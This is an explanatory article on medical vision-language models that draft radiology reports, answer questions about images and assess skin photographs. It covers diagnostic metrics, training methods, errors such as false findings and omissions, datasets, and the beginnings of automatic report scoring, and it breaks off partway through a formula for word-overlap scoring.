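# Vision-language models in medicine: report writing, questions about medical images, and how reliable they are

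## What medical vision-language models are and what they are asked to do

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can describe a chest X-ray or answer a question about a photograph of a mole. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are vision-language models. In medicine, developers and hospitals mainly want to use them to draft radiologists' reports on scans, answer questions about medical images, and assess photographs of skin.

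Authors use the term "vision-language model" differently. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that produce images as well as text. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that only match images to existing text. Drafting a report or answering a question requires a system that produces text.

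Much of the research concerns the chest X-ray, which *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026) describes as the most common imaging procedure in the world.

### How a radiology report comes about

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images. The work begins with a request from another doctor, such as an emergency physician whose patient is short of breath. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, advises that the request include the relevant signs and symptoms, and says a specific question can help. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), a clear question may let the radiologist name a few likely diagnoses instead of giving a textbook list.

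A radiographer then takes the images. A chest X-ray may consist of one or two pictures, while a CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that can number in the hundreds. The radiologist reads the new images alongside any earlier scans of the patient, because a shadow on the lung that has not changed in five years usually means something different from one that appeared last month. Radiologists also consult the patient's history, laboratory results and health record (Alfattni, 2026, *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*), so part of what goes into a report is not in the images.

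Most of the medical content is in two parts of the report, the findings and the impression. The findings describe what the radiologist sees, often including what looks normal. The impression explains what this means for the patient, with a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of alternatives where appropriate, and any further tests the radiologist suggests. The American College of Radiology also expects radiologists to answer the clinical question in the report, or explain why they can't, and to mention anything that limited the examination.

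Once the radiologist proofreads and signs the report, it becomes the definitive record of the examination. Sometimes a preliminary report goes out earlier because the treating doctor cannot wait. If the final version differs in an important way, the treating doctor needs to be told promptly. Urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung or a badly misplaced tube, also need to reach the doctor promptly, and radiologists often report them by telephone.

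### Why hospitals want help

The number of scans is growing faster than the number of people who can read them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service answered, puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. Complex imaging in England, mainly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in a year, while the UK consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. More than a million examinations in 2024/25 missed the 28-day target for a report. The College campaigns for more training posts, and the 32% figure, unlike the growth figures, depends on its own estimate of what safe care requires.

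In the United States, the American College of Radiology expects the shortage to stay about the same if nobody acts. The share of American radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Poorer countries have far fewer radiologists. Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people in 2015, according to *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*.

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time on reporting, so reporting is the obvious place to save time. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, argues in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that an AI-written draft saves doctors from starting a report from scratch. He also warns that software which flags abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because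 they have to check every alert. Drafts need checking too, which reduces the time saved on writing.

### The three uses

Report generation means producing the text of a report from the image itself. Wu, Kulbay and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Connecting Images and Text*, describe how it could fit into a radiologist's day. The model processes the images in the background and fills in sections of the report. The radiologist then interprets the images and edits the text, which remains a draft report until the radiologist signs it. The task is demanding because nobody tells the model where to look. It has to describe what matters in the image and leave out what does not, and a good report may also depend on the clinical question and earlier scans. The company Harrison.ai, in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, aims for a system that takes account of clinical history and prior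 imaging and drafts a structured report.

In visual question answering, the user supplies an image and a question about it, such as "Is there fluid around the left lung?" or "Which of these four diagnoses fits best?" The user might be a doctor, a student or a patient with a scan on a phone. Mehmood and colleagues note that some questions call for close analysis of the image and others draw on medical knowledge. This complicates testing because a model can sometimes reach the right answer from knowledge alone.

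The third use, assessing skin, starts from a photograph taken with an ordinary camera or through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifying lens). The user may add the patient's age or say how long a spot has been there. The output may be a list of possible diagnoses or advice on whether to see a doctor. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that one system, SkinGPT-4, combined images with clinical concepts and physicians' notes. Unlike in radiology, anyone can take the picture, in any light, and the output may reach the patient without a specialist checking it.

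### How they differ from other medical AI

Hospitals already use a good deal of imaging software that is not a vision-language model, such as image classifiers. A classifier takes a scan and outputs a label from a fixed list, usually with a score, such as "pneumothorax, 0.87" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung). Wu and colleagues explain that such a model learns the boundary between classes, such as liver and kidney images. It cannot report a condition missing from its list. A vision-language model generates sentences and has no such list, so it can describe a rare finding, give its size and position, and relate it to the patient's symptoms, but it can also fluently describe something that is not there.

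Other products work only with text. Rad AI's Impressions, for example, writes the impression from the findings that a radiologist has dictated, according to Imaging Technology News. Because this type of software never receives the image, it cannot detect a broken rib that the radiologist overlooked. A vision-language model does receive the image, and a component called the vision encoder turns it into numbers that the language model can use. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* covers both approaches under the same heading, and the two are easy to confuse in practice. In 2025, 11% of UK radiology departments used AI to draft reports, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, but that figure does not show how many of the tools worked from the image.

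Vision-language models fall into two broad groups. General-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, have many uses, including medicine. Medical models learn mainly from medical images and text, although many start out as general-purpose models. Wu and colleagues argue that models trained on internet data need further training on medical data before they suit biomedical work. Their example is that a model without medical training may not recognise that "fatty liver" and "steatosis" mean the same thing in a report. That view was reasonable for the models of the time, but how the newest general-purpose models compare with medical ones remains an open question. Companies replace general-purpose models every few months, and most published studies tested versions older than those in use in December 2026, so each result applies to the version tested and the date of the test.

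### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures come up in almost every study of diagnostic tools. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% checks them all.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Here it flags 18 of the 20 patients with a collapsed lung and misses 2. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Here it does not flag 931 of the 980 patients without a collapsed lung, and it wrongly flags the other 49.

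| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The tool flags 67 patients and 18 of them have the condition, so the value is 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four alerts are false, even though both of the other figures look high. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

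If 200 of the 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same tool would flag 180 of them correctly and 40 other patients wrongly, and its positive predictive value would rise to 82%. A result from cases with a lot of disease therefore does not carry over directly to routine practice. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* applies the same reasoning to software that detects brain bleeds, where an alert is more trustworthy in a high-risk group, such as trauma patients, than among emergency patients in general. Serious conditions are often rare in routine imaging. For example, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* assumes that 1% of chest X-rays in a general referral population show a detectable lung cancer.

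Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be very misleading here. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 980 of the 1,000 patients, so it would score 98% while missing every collapsed lung.

These measures require a yes or no for each patient, but a generated report is written in sentences, so somebody has to decide whether "a tiny pneumothorax is difficult to exclude" counts as a yes.

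### False findings, omissions and clinically significant errors

The following draft report is an invented example. The patient is a 72-year-old woman who has just had a central line inserted, a thin tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Her doctor wants to know whether the line is in the right place and whether the needle used to insert it has punctured a lung.

> **Findings:** The tip of the line is in the superior vena cava. Both lungs are fully expanded. There is a small left pleural effusion, unchanged. The heart is normal in size.
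>
> **Impression:** Line in good position. No pneumothorax.

Suppose the X-ray actually shows a collapsed right lung and some calcium in the wall of the aorta. There is no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the patient has never had a chest X-ray before.

The effusion is a false finding, one that appears in the text but not in the image. Many papers call this a hallucination. The word "unchanged" is also false, because there is no earlier scan to compare with. The collapsed lung is an omission, a relevant finding missing from the text. A false finding corresponds to a false alert in the table above, and an omission corresponds to a missed patient.

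A clinically significant error is one that could change the patient's care. Missing the collapsed lung is clearly one, because the woman may need close observation or a drain, and her doctor asked about exactly this. The draft also omits the calcium, but calcium is common at 72 and would not change her care. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a collapsed lung and calcium in the aorta in *CRIMSON*, and they add that age matters, because calcium that is normal at 75 may need action at 25. The false effusion is harder to judge, because it could lead to an unnecessary ultrasound scan, or the treating doctor could ignore it.

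Some errors get a detail of a real finding wrong, as the draft would have done if it had reported the collapsed lung on the left instead of the right. Baharoon and colleagues treat the wrong side as a significant error and a slightly different position within the same lobe as negligible. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) also singles out reports that contradict themselves, for example by describing a structure after stating that it is absent. Its grading instructions class these contradictions as critical because they undermine doctors' trust in the whole report.

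Researchers usually count these errors by comparing the generated text with a reference report, which a radiologist wrote about the same scan, rather than with the image itself. Baharoon and colleagues define a false finding as an abnormality that appears in the generated report but not in the reference report. If the radiologist left out a small effusion that was really there, this definition counts a model's correct mention of it as a false finding.

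### The kinds of study

Automatic scoring is the cheapest way to test report generation. Researchers run a model on stored images, often thousands, and software compares each output with the reference report a radiologist wrote. The scores can show which of two models produces text closer to the radiologists' reports. They indicate whether the remaining differences would harm a patient only as far as they match radiologists' own judgement.

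Question-answering tests measure how often a model gives the right answer to a fixed set of questions about images. Because a model can get the right answer from the wording of the question or from general knowledge, some researchers repeat the test without the image to get a score called the text-only baseline. Others keep the image and change something else, such as the phrasing of the question, the stated age of the patient or the writing printed on the scan. These experiments can show what the model's output depends on.

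In blinded comparisons, doctors judge the quality of reports without knowing whether a radiologist or a model wrote them. Their ratings are more informative when they also see the images, since a well-written report can be wrong.

None of this shows what happens when a radiologist works with a draft. Researchers study that through reader studies, in which doctors interpret a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions, with and without the model's help. These studies can measure how long doctors take and what errors they make, including errors they accept from the draft. They cannot fully reproduce a working day, with its interruptions and long run of normal scans.

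*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the evidence behind 173 commercial products, sorts studies on a scale that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. The lowest levels cover technical feasibility and the accuracy of the software on its own. Higher levels cover the software's effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, then on treatment, patient outcomes and society. Automatic scores and question-answering tests belong near the bottom of the scale, and reader studies belong in the middle.

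External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It shows whether the model still performs well with different scanners, patients and reporting habits. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues caution that most of the impressive results come from retrospective studies, which use past cases, and that performance may drop in prospective studies, which follow new patients as they arrive.

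Studies of hospital use, which look at real patients and real reports, can measure how long patients wait for a result, how much radiologists change the drafts and, with long enough follow-up, whether treatment changes. They are weaker at showing cause and effect, because a department that introduces a new tool may also hire staff or change its rota in the same months, and the effects are hard to separate without a comparison group.

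## How the models are built and trained

### From an X-ray to a sentence

The X-ray in the invented example above may be two or three thousand pixels wide, but software usually shrinks such an image before the model receives it. Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 works with images of 896 × 896 pixels, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Shrinking saves computation, but it can erase fine detail such as the thin line at the edge of a partly collapsed lung.

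The vision encoder divides the image into small squares called patches. An image of 896 × 896 pixels has 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds the patch's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the others. A black patch near the ribs means little by itself, but it suggests a collapsed lung if the neighbouring patches show the lung's edge with no blood vessels beyond it.

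A language model also works with vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The encoder's vectors are of a different kind, so a connecting layer has to translate them. Most models use a projector, a small network that converts visual vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. *CWCD* (2026) writes the two steps as

$$I' = E_{img}(I), \qquad v = \lambda(I')$$

where *I* is the image, *E* the encoder, *I'* the visual features, *λ* the projector and *v* the resulting image tokens. These go into the same sequence as the tokens of the instruction, such as "Write the findings", and the language model processes everything together. Many models merge patches along the way to keep the sequence short. MedGemma 1.5 ends up with 256 image tokens per picture.

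The alternative is cross-attention, which keeps the text sequence short by leaving the image out of it. Extra layers in the language model compare each word position with all the visual vectors, give each vector a weight, and feed the weighted average into that position. These layers need training of their own. *Findings-aware Language-Image Pretraining for CT Volume Interpretation* (2026) connects a CT encoder to a text decoder in this way.

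The model then writes the report one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that token added. The probability of a whole report *r*, given the image tokens *v* and the instruction *u*, is the product of all these steps:

$$p(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

Here *r*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *r*₍<ₜ₎ are the tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the report. Each word depends on both the image and the words already written. Once the woman's draft begins "Both lungs are", "fully expanded" becomes far more likely than any description of a collapse. No step in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the image.

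### Matching images with reports

The encoder must first learn which features of an X-ray matter. Expert labels are expensive, but hospitals already have millions of images paired with reports. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConVIRT, a method for training the encoder on these pairs. ConVIRT inspired OpenAI's CLIP, which did the same with photographs and captions from the internet.

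Training takes a batch of *N* image-report pairs. The image encoder turns image *i* into a vector **v**ᵢ, and a separate text encoder turns a sentence from its report into a vector **u**ᵢ of the same length. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_i^{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\tau}}$$

Here *s*ᵢₖ is the cosine similarity of **v**ᵢ and **u**ₖ, the vectors of image *i* and text *k*. It ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. The denominator sums over all *N* texts in the batch, so the fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text out of *N* candidates. The loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The lower the temperature *τ*, the more small differences in similarity affect the probability. If an image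 has a similarity of 0.8 with its own text and 0.3 and 0.1 with the two other texts in a batch of three, the right text gets a probability of 62% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99% at 0.1.

A second loss, marked "text" below, does the same in reverse and picks the right image for each text. The total is a weighted average of both over the batch, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$L = \frac{w\,(L_1^{\text{image}} + \dots + L_N^{\text{image}}) + (1-w)\,(L_1^{\text{text}} + \dots + L_N^{\text{text}})}{N}$$

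Zhang and colleagues tested an encoder trained this way on four classification tasks. In all four, it needed only a tenth as many labelled images to match or beat an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs.

The contrastive loss treats every text in the batch except the image's own as wrong. In radiology that is often untrue, since "No pleural effusion" fits most of the X-rays in a batch. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* that if *m* texts in the batch are true of an image, an encoder that used only medical facts would score them all equally. The paired text would then get a probability of at most 1/*m*, so the loss could not fall below log *m*, or about 3.7 for 40 texts. Training can push the loss lower only through features that identify the pair without describing the disease, such as a radiologist's choice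 of words or a marker at the edge of the film.

Gao and colleagues observed this on MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays. The loss kept falling during training, but the encoder's accuracy at pointing to an enlarged heart dropped from a peak of 39.4% to 21.3% at the end. With batches of 1,024, the encoder learned almost nothing. Both failures also appeared with artificial pictures of cubes and spheres whose captions overlapped in the same way, which is good evidence that the overlap is enough to cause them. Gao and colleagues propose counting a text as a match whenever its statements agree with the image's own report. With this change, training remained stable with batches of up to 2,048.

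An encoder can also be trained without text. In *RadJEPA*, Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 840,000 X-rays without reports, partly because an encoder trained on reports can pick up their biases. Contrastive training is also weak on negation, since "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by only one word. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that further training aimed at negation helped, but slightly reduced performance on prompts without negation.

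### Why the next-word loss favours normal reports

The language model learns to write reports through a different loss, which Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, give as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ come from a radiologist's report, *x* is everything the model receives, including the image, and *θ* is the model's adjustable parameters. At each position, the model receives the radiologist's words so far, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the radiologist's next word.

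Suppose nine out of ten training reports say there is no pleural effusion, and the encoder's output is too unclear to separate the tenth case from the rest. The model minimizes its loss by giving "no" a probability of 90% every time. Its average loss at that word is then 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. If the software always picks the most probable word, as it does in many published tests, every report will say there is no effusion, even for patients who have one.

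The loss also gives every token the same weight. In a report of 100 tokens, the "no" in "no collapsed lung" counts for a hundredth of the total, the same as a "the". A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning stock phrases and their usual order. *SURE-Med* (2025) tries to counter this by giving more weight to sentences that mention rare diseases.

In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one CT model, CT-CHAT, produced the same normal report for 28.9% of test scans, while the radiologists' most common report accounted for 0.8%. Across the four models they examined, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 9% for the rarest quarter of conditions and from 19% to 30% for the most common quarter.

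Researchers disagree about where the information gets lost. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found that simple classifiers beat the corresponding vision-language model on all 18 abnormalities tested, and concluded that the main problem is the quality of the visual features. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this by swapping in better encoders. A classifier attached to the encoder improved from 0.385 to 0.512 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. A conventional vision-language model stayed at about 0.19 with all three encoders. The better encoders supplied more information, but the text did not reflect it, which suggests that the information is lost because of how the models learn to write, at least with datasets of this size.

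The reports are also incomplete, because radiologists often don't mention what is normal. *SemEnrich* (2026) added missing normal findings to 58.8% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports, and added "normal heart size" to 22%. A model trained on the original reports learns from texts in which a heart that isn't mentioned usually looked normal.

### A training pipeline: Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.ai's model for plain X-rays and mammograms, released in July 2026, combines these methods. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes three stages of training. The company starts with an existing language model and trains it further on radiology reports, so that it learns their vocabulary before it receives any images.

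In the next stage, the vision encoder learns from about six million image-report instances through contrastive training. The company adds hard negatives, wrong descriptions that closely resemble the right one. For an X-ray with a small effusion on the left, a hard negative might be "small right pleural effusion". The encoder can't tell the two descriptions apart by topic or style, so it has to learn which side the effusion is on. Across the set, the hard negatives alter many clinically important details, and they get harder as the encoder improves. Unlike the randomly chosen reports that Gao and colleagues criticise, a well-made hard negative really is false for the image.

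Finally, the developers connect the encoder to the language model and train the combination on questions and answers. They turned real cases into conversations in which a user might ask for an overall assessment, check a suspected finding, ask where it is, or compare the image with an earlier one. Rare conditions appear more often in these conversations than in practice, which counteracts the tendency to write normal reports. The company used about 6.5 million studies and roughly 18 million conversations. It left out a separate training stage on image captions, which is common for general-purpose models, because its experiments showed no effect.

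When the model is in use, Harrison.ai also applies a technique inspired by contrastive decoding. In one published version, the software compares the word probabilities for the real image with those for a distorted copy, and favours words that are more likely with the real one. This could suppress a "no effusion" that the model would write for any X-ray. Harrison.ai does not disclose its version of the technique or the model's architecture or size, so outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributes to results such as the model's scores on a mock radiology exam.

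MedGemma 1.5 is built on Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model. The developers kept the vision encoder from the previous version of MedGemma unchanged and trained the language model further on medical data. They then used distillation, training the model to reproduce the word probabilities of stronger or more specialised "teacher" models, including ones for CT and MRI. After that, they used reinforcement learning.

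### Reinforcement learning on a clinical reward

A model trained on radiologists' reports learns to imitate one particular report for each case, although many different reports could be equally good. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* that models pick up the stock phrases of the hospitals whose reports they were trained on and then do worse at other hospitals. Microsoft Research published their method, UniRG, in January 2026. It scores whole reports instead of single words.

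They began with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general-purpose model, and trained it in the usual way on four public sets of chest X-rays. They then had the model write 16 reports for each X-ray. Software gave each report *k* a reward *R*ₖ, and the training method, called GRPO, judged it against the rest of its group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

Training makes reports with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The model no longer has to match the radiologist's report word for word, so a report that describes the collapsed lung in unusual words can still get a high reward if the scoring software recognises the description.

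The reward began as a weighted sum of three comparisons with the reference report: similarity of meaning (37.0%), agreement on 14 common conditions (25.3%), and overlap in the findings and how they relate (37.7%). In the next round, Liu and colleagues added the term 1/(*e* + 1), where *e* is the number of clinical errors that another language model counts in the report. This term is 1 for a report without errors, 0.5 for one error, and 0.2 for four, so removing the only error in a report raises the term much more than removing one of many.

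The resulting model, UniRG-CXR, ranked first on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for X-ray reports. When GPT-4 counted the errors, 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports had at most one, compared with 16.1% for the medical model MedVersa and 3.1% for MedGemma. The shares with four or more errors were 14.8% for UniRG-CXR, 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. In a comparison using only MIMIC-CXR, combining reinforcement learning with ordinary training worked better than either by itself. The original model scored 0.63 on the leaderboard's main measure, where higher is better. Ordinary training raised this to 0.96, reinforcement learning to 0.95, and the two together to 1.11.

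These gains are partly circular. The leaderboard's main score uses the same components as the reward, and the error count is used in both training and testing. The separate check on individual diseases relied on the labelling software behind part of the reward. The improvement in RaTEScore is better evidence because that measure was not part of the reward. The model also beat its competitors on 11,815 studies from a private collection that it had not trained on. Software produced all of these scores, however, and a reward can train a model to score well without helping patients.

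Other teams have also had problems with rewards during training. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for pointing to the right area got better at that but did not describe the findings more accurately. *REVA-PO* (2026) reports that training collapsed early whenever the reward was agreement on a list of diagnoses, because the scores varied too much between reports on the same image. Its developers went back to BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. Liu and colleagues consider BLEU only weakly related to medical correctness and gave it no weight.

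### Earlier scans, other views and the patient's history

Besides a frontal X-ray, radiologists normally have other views, the clinical history and earlier scans. A side view, for example, can reveal something hidden behind the heart. Kang and colleagues measured how these inputs affected the reports written by a version of MedGemma-4B fine-tuned to use them. The table shows how closely its reports agreed with the reference reports on medical findings, out of 100, as they added each input in turn.

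| Input | Findings | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| All views | 41.9 | 53.4 |
| + reason for the examination | 42.0 | 55.0 |
| + how the images were taken | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| + earlier scans and reports | 43.4 | 57.1 |

The impression improved about twice as much as the findings, which makes sense because the impression is supposed to answer the referring doctor's question. Earlier scans added little to the findings, though the model could use only three images from earlier examinations.

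Radiologists write words such as "unchanged", "new" and "worse" after comparing the current image with an earlier one. If the training data include only the current image with the report, nothing in the model's input explains why the report says "unchanged". The model can learn only how often the word occurs and in which kinds of sentence. It will then write the word at about that rate for new patients, including the woman in the example, who had never had a chest X-ray before.

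Kang and colleagues counted how often models compare a scan with earlier ones they weren't given. A model trained without context used words of comparison in 22.9% of its findings and 43.8% of its impressions, while a model trained with context used them in 10.7% and 25.8%. The count is rough because its list of 33 words included "increased" and "stable", which can also describe a single image. Still, even the model trained with context often described changes it had no way of assessing.

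Developers can also remove the comparisons from the training text, as Google did when it pretrained MedGemma 1.5 on chest X-ray reports. That should reduce invented comparisons, but the model then has to learn to make real ones from other data.

A model that is given a patient's earlier report can simply copy it. Liu and colleagues therefore compared models with a baseline that submits the previous report unchanged. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma scored only slightly higher than this baseline. UniRG-CXR scored clearly higher, even when the disease had progressed or improved. The models did best on cases in which nothing had changed.

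### What CT and MRI demand

A chest CT with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels holds nearly 79 million values. A finding may occupy only a few of them, on two or three neighbouring slices. The model has to combine information across slices, but a language model becomes slow and expensive to run when the input is very long.

MedGemma 1.5 treats a three-dimensional scan as a series of flat images. It takes at most 85 slices, which amount to 21,760 image tokens. If a scan has more, the model uses 85 evenly spaced slices, so it leaves out about 70% of a 300-slice scan. A large tumour will still appear in the selected slices, but a nodule three millimetres wide could fall between two of them.

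Encoders built for whole volumes avoid the selection but still have to compress the scan. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues, 2026) compared systems whose encoders produced between 640 and 65,536 tokens per scan. Projectors then reduced the number of tokens by a factor of up to 64. Some projectors average neighbouring tokens, which preserves the layout of the body but blurs small details. Others use a fixed number of learned queries to collect information from the whole scan, which is more flexible but loses the orderly layout.

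Cropping the scan to the relevant part of the body before encoding it, so that no tokens encoded the air around the patient, was the most reliable improvement. It helped in 19 of 20 settings, by an average of 3.7 points out of 100 with one encoder and 1.1 with another. Higher resolution did not help on average. The choice of encoder mattered more than that of language model. The best systems reached an F1 of just under 0.50 on both chest and abdominal CT, still far from reporting every abnormality correctly.

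Brightness is another difficulty. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, where water is 0, air is about −1,000 and dense bone can be well above 1,000, but MedGemma's encoder accepts only 256 levels per colour channel. If these had to cover the range from −1,024 to 1,024, each level would span eight units, and the grey and white matter of the brain would look almost the same. Google therefore puts three versions of each slice into the red, green and blue channels: the full range, a range for soft tissue (−135 to 215), and a narrow one for the brain and fresh bleeding (0 to 80). MRI has no fixed scale, so the software adjusts each volume to its own darkest and brightest points. An MRI examination also usually includes several series of the same body part, taken with different settings, which must share the same 85 places.

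Less training data is also available for CT, where the largest public collections each have about 25,000 scans with reports. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, combined five sources to reach 90,678 scans. Hospitals describe the same finding in different words and in a different order, so pooling their reports unchanged gives the model conflicting examples. The team therefore used a language model to rewrite all the reports in one format. Training on the rewritten reports improved accuracy, particularly on scans from other hospitals. However, the rewriting also removed statements about what was absent, so a model trained this way sees few examples of phrases like "no pneumothorax", which can be what the referring doctor wants to know.

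### Retrieving similar reports

Developers can supplement what a model learned in training by giving it similar past cases, a method called retrieval. The software turns the new image into a vector, finds the stored images with the closest vectors, and adds their reports to the model's instructions. It can also search the report texts directly or look for past patients with the same predicted abnormalities, which is one option in *MARCH* (2026). A hospital can use retrieval with its own archive and without retraining the model.

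The retrieved reports are about other patients, however. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model from 2023, using 100 studies from MIMIC-CXR. With three retrieved reports, the F1 for its findings rose from 0.20 to 0.40, but 76% of its reports contained a finding that was in the retrieved reports and not in the patient's reference report. Chance overlap would explain only 18%. When the researchers deliberately supplied unsuitable reports, the 76% rose to 98% and the F1 fell to 0.04.

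Much of this was copying. In 95% of the generated reports, at least eight consecutive words came from a retrieved report and did not appear in the reference. One described a "large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" that belonged to another patient. The search contributed to the problem by returning at least one abnormal case for 24 of 28 normal X-rays, because the image vectors reflected anatomy and the way the image was taken more than disease. Retrieved reports with higher similarity scores were no safer to use.

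This was a small pilot with an old model that missed most findings even without retrieval, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The weakness in the search is likely to be more general. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, working with CT and a different search method, also got better results when they chose past reports by predicted disease as well as image similarity. F1 rose from 0.39 with image similarity alone to 0.49. But the language model in their system receives only a list of predicted conditions, the retrieved reports and basic patient data, so a nodule size in its report, for example, can't come from the patient's own scan.

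Another way to limit the damage is to retrieve key phrases instead of whole reports. *AR-RRG* (2026) describes systems that do this and points out that a whole report covers many parts of the chest, only some of which are relevant to the new patient.

### Where the public training data come from

Much of the training data in published research comes from a few public collections. The figures below for chest X-ray sets are from Liu and colleagues, and those for CT sets are from Suprijadi and colleagues.

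| Dataset | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston |
| CheXpert Plus | 223,462 pairs of chest X-rays and reports | Stanford, California |
| ReXGradient | 140,000 chest X-ray studies for training | Many sites across the United States |
| IU-Xray | 7,470 pairs of chest X-rays and reports | Indiana |
| CT-RATE | 25,692 chest CT scans with reports | Istanbul |
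| Merlin | 25,494 abdominal CT scans with reports | Stanford, California |

Companies often have more. Harrison.ai's 6.5 million studies are nearly 30 times as many as MIMIC-CXR contains, but outside researchers can't inspect them.

The MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, CT-RATE and Merlin datasets each come from a single hospital or hospital system. A model trained on one of them also learns patterns specific to that institution's scanners, patients and radiologists, such as which normal findings the radiologists mention and how readily they call a faint shadow pneumonia. If the test cases come from the same place, learning these patterns raises the model's score, and the test can't show how well the model would do elsewhere.

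The results for MedGemma 1.5, which trained on MIMIC-CXR, suggest how large this advantage can be. It was only slightly better than the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash at identifying five conditions on those X-rays, with an F1 of 41.5 against 37.8 out of 100. But its full reports scored 27.2 for overlap with the radiologists' findings, while Gemini's scored 7.4. Some of that gap may reflect real medical skill, since a full report covers far more than five conditions, but familiarity with how Boston radiologists write probably explains a good part of it.

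UniRG-CXR's results on unfamiliar data indicate that training on data from several hospitals helps. But all four of its training sets, and the private collection used to test it, come from the United States, so a hospital in Rwanda or Japan would still need to test the model on its own patients.

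## Automatic scoring of generated radiology reports

Nearly every paper on report generation relies on automatic scoring, because software can compare 10,000 generated reports with their reference reports without taking a radiologist's time. A model's result is usually its average score over the test set. The software never receives the X-ray, so a score measures only agreement with one radiologist's text. Different methods compare words, diagnoses, findings or errors.

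### Word overlap

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The n-gram precision is the share of the generated report's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(c_{\text{gen}}(g),\, c_{\text{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} c_{\text{gen}}(g)}$$

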